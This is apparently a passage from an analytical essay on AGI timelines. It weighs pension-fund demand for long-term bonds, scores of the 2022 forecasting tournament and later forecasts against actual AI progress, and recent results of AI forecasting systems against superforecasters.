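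Pension funds and insurers own less, but they are important buyers of long-term bonds because they have promised payments decades ahead. Suppose a pension fund owes $100 in today's purchasing power in thirty years. It can cover this exactly with an inflation-linked bond that costs $43.82 at a yield of 2.75%. If the fund sells the bond and yields immediately fall by one percentage point, buying it back costs $59.16, about $15 more than the fund received.

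A fund that keeps the bond can pay its pensioners whatever happens to yields, even after a boom. If humanity went extinct, the fund would owe nothing. A manager who expects AGI soon could therefore still have good reason to hold the bond.

Demand of this kind can push yields far from what growth forecasts would justify. In 2021, Britain sold its fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Under the benchmark formula, with 1% for impatience and 1 for θ, that yield would mean buyers expected their consumption to shrink by 3.4% a year for fifty years. But a pension fund could buy the bond to match its promised payments without expecting any such decline.

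Even so, a minority of traders can influence the price, and they have more influence when other owners ignore growth forecasts. By the wealth-weighted estimate used earlier, if investors who see a 90% chance of a boom or extinction hold 5% of bond investors' wealth, they raise the thirty-year yield by 0.15 percentage points. If investors with 60% of the wealth never trade on growth forecasts, the believers hold an eighth of the remaining wealth and raise the yield by 0.4 points.

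Investors who hold bonds regardless of growth also leave fewer for everyone else, which lowers yields. Without AI, yields may therefore be lower than a growth forecast alone would suggest, so AI could account for more of the actual yield. But bond prices should still move when active traders change their beliefs.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

In the 2022 persuasion tournament, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions before ChatGPT came out, which allows a direct comparison. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* to show the probability each group gave to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

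| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an academic benchmark | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on unexpectedly fast progress in AI, so they are closer to a single result than to four independent ones. A single result would favour the experts' forecasts by about 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent and the four ratios could be multiplied.

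Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, though experts did worse on some. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

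Specialists in AI and in climate technology expected faster change in their fields than superforecasters did. This made the specialists more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI specialists' success may therefore partly reflect optimism about their own field, which would mislead them if progress slowed.

### Recent forecasts of AI progress

LEAP's early results show similar underestimates. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The model came out in December 2025, five years before the forecast date.

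Superforecasters no longer always expect slower progress than experts. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. While the survey was open, the length of task that AI could complete at that success rate doubled from 1.5 hours to 3.1 hours, with Mythos. If it doesn't reach eight hours until 2030, it will have doubled less than once every two and a half years.

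In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Only company leaders had mostly overestimated it. Some of the forecasts he used appear below.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, who was more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
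| Software task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

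Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so these results support his side. He also reports his mistakes, including giving AI only a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only one period of rapid progress. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress would have done well, and many of the results have the same cause.

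Todd's rule of thumb is that events company leaders predicted within six months took six to 18 months. It is unclear how to apply this to longer forecasts, such as Hassabis's in October that AGI would arrive within two to three years. If leaders are wrong by up to a year however far ahead they forecast, AGI would arrive by late 2030. If events take up to three times as long as leaders say, it could arrive as late as 2035.

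AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a less favourable record. By September, only one of its five settled predictions had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The site selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. It also counts predictions that come true late as misses, so its results are compatible with Todd's.

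The AI Digest volunteers show that a heavily selected group can still be accurate. They predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, predicting 88% when the best model reached 80.9%, but underestimated Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, predicting 62% when the result was 82%. Their short timelines did not lead them to overestimate benchmark progress in general.

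But the volunteers who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasting benchmarks well for a year is therefore weak evidence that someone's timeline is right.

### From benchmark scores to economic growth

Two people can agree about benchmarks and still have timelines decades apart. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagree mainly about how much high scores reflect progress towards AGI. People who expected rapid gains in AI's measured abilities have been more accurate about benchmarks, but that doesn't settle how much closer those gains bring us to AGI.

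Forecasts of practical effects have a mixed record. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined its 2019 Metaculus questions after 69 of the 111 had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but somewhat overestimated economic indicators. More recently, the AI Digest volunteers expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

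Revenue is a more direct measure of economic growth than a test score, but it is still an indirect one. The $100 billion in revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026 is about 0.3% of US output. Even if forecasters had been wrong about this revenue by a factor of two, the difference would be too small to affect whether the economy grows 2% or 30% a year.

Forecasters have been right so far about the economy as a whole. Most did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that none have appeared. This is only weak evidence against explosive growth, because its supporters mostly expect it to come after AI can replace human workers. Economists' forecast of 2.5% growth for 2025–2029 cannot be scored until after 2029.

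Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to whose forecasts about extinction to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the settled questions and their views on long-term risks.

Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave a 1% chance. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome was very likely.

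### What the trades have earned

Someone who believed in short timelines in January 2023 could have made money either by buying AI shares or by betting against long-term bonds. Nvidia's share price rose about ninefold over 2023 and 2024. On the assumptions used earlier, a short position in a thirty-year inflation-linked bond would have gained about 30% by August 2026, up from 26% in May.

Nvidia's rise suggests that stock investors underestimated demand for AI in early 2023, much as superforecasters underestimated what AI could do. But anyone choosing Nvidia as evidence now already knows that it rose, and a few shares rise enormously in almost any period. A fairer test would use a list of AI shares published in advance. The Situational Awareness fund chose its investments in advance, but borrowing magnified its returns, so they don't cleanly measure forecasting skill either.

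A profitable trade supports the belief behind it only if the profit was more likely when the belief was true than when it was false. Suppose yields had an 80% chance of rising if short timelines were correct and a 50% chance if they were wrong. Someone who thought short timelines were 50% likely should raise that to 62% after seeing yields rise. If the chance under short timelines were 55% instead of 80%, they should raise it only to 52%. The smaller change is more realistic, since there were many other reasons for yields to rise, and they tended to fall around major releases of closed AI models.

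A loss doesn't prove that an investor's belief was wrong. Investors who bought long-term bonds in 2023 expecting ordinary growth have lost money, even though growth has stayed ordinary.

### AI forecasting systems

In 2026 AI systems began to match top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about economic data, conflicts and other events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July. The best system, from Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

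Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. It also suspected that AI systems were copying prediction markets. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

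Dominus (2026) examined this second objection in *The copier line*. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August. Of those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the market price they had received, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. That group includes the superforecasters' median forecast, so humans didn't clearly improve on the market either.

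*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) answers the first objection with a more recent human comparison, between ten professional Metaculus forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

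Other contests give similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's summer tournament. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but he cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

A system can enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits forecasts, and the Metaculus contests also use short-term questions. These results don't show that AI can forecast AGI decades ahead, because nobody can yet score an AI system's forecast for 2045.

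AI systems also share human forecasters' main weakness, which is underestimating AI progress. The blogger Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading forecasters of both kinds have done so every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Replacing human forecasters with AI might therefore not correct the errors in their timelines.

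AI forecasters and bond investors disagree most about a conditional question, whether growth will become explosive if AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. About a year later, specialists told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

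The institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the result differs, which lets them score forecasts about cause and effect. They cannot do that with the real economy, so even an excellent score in Freeciv would be only indirect evidence that an AI system can predict how AGI would affect economic growth.
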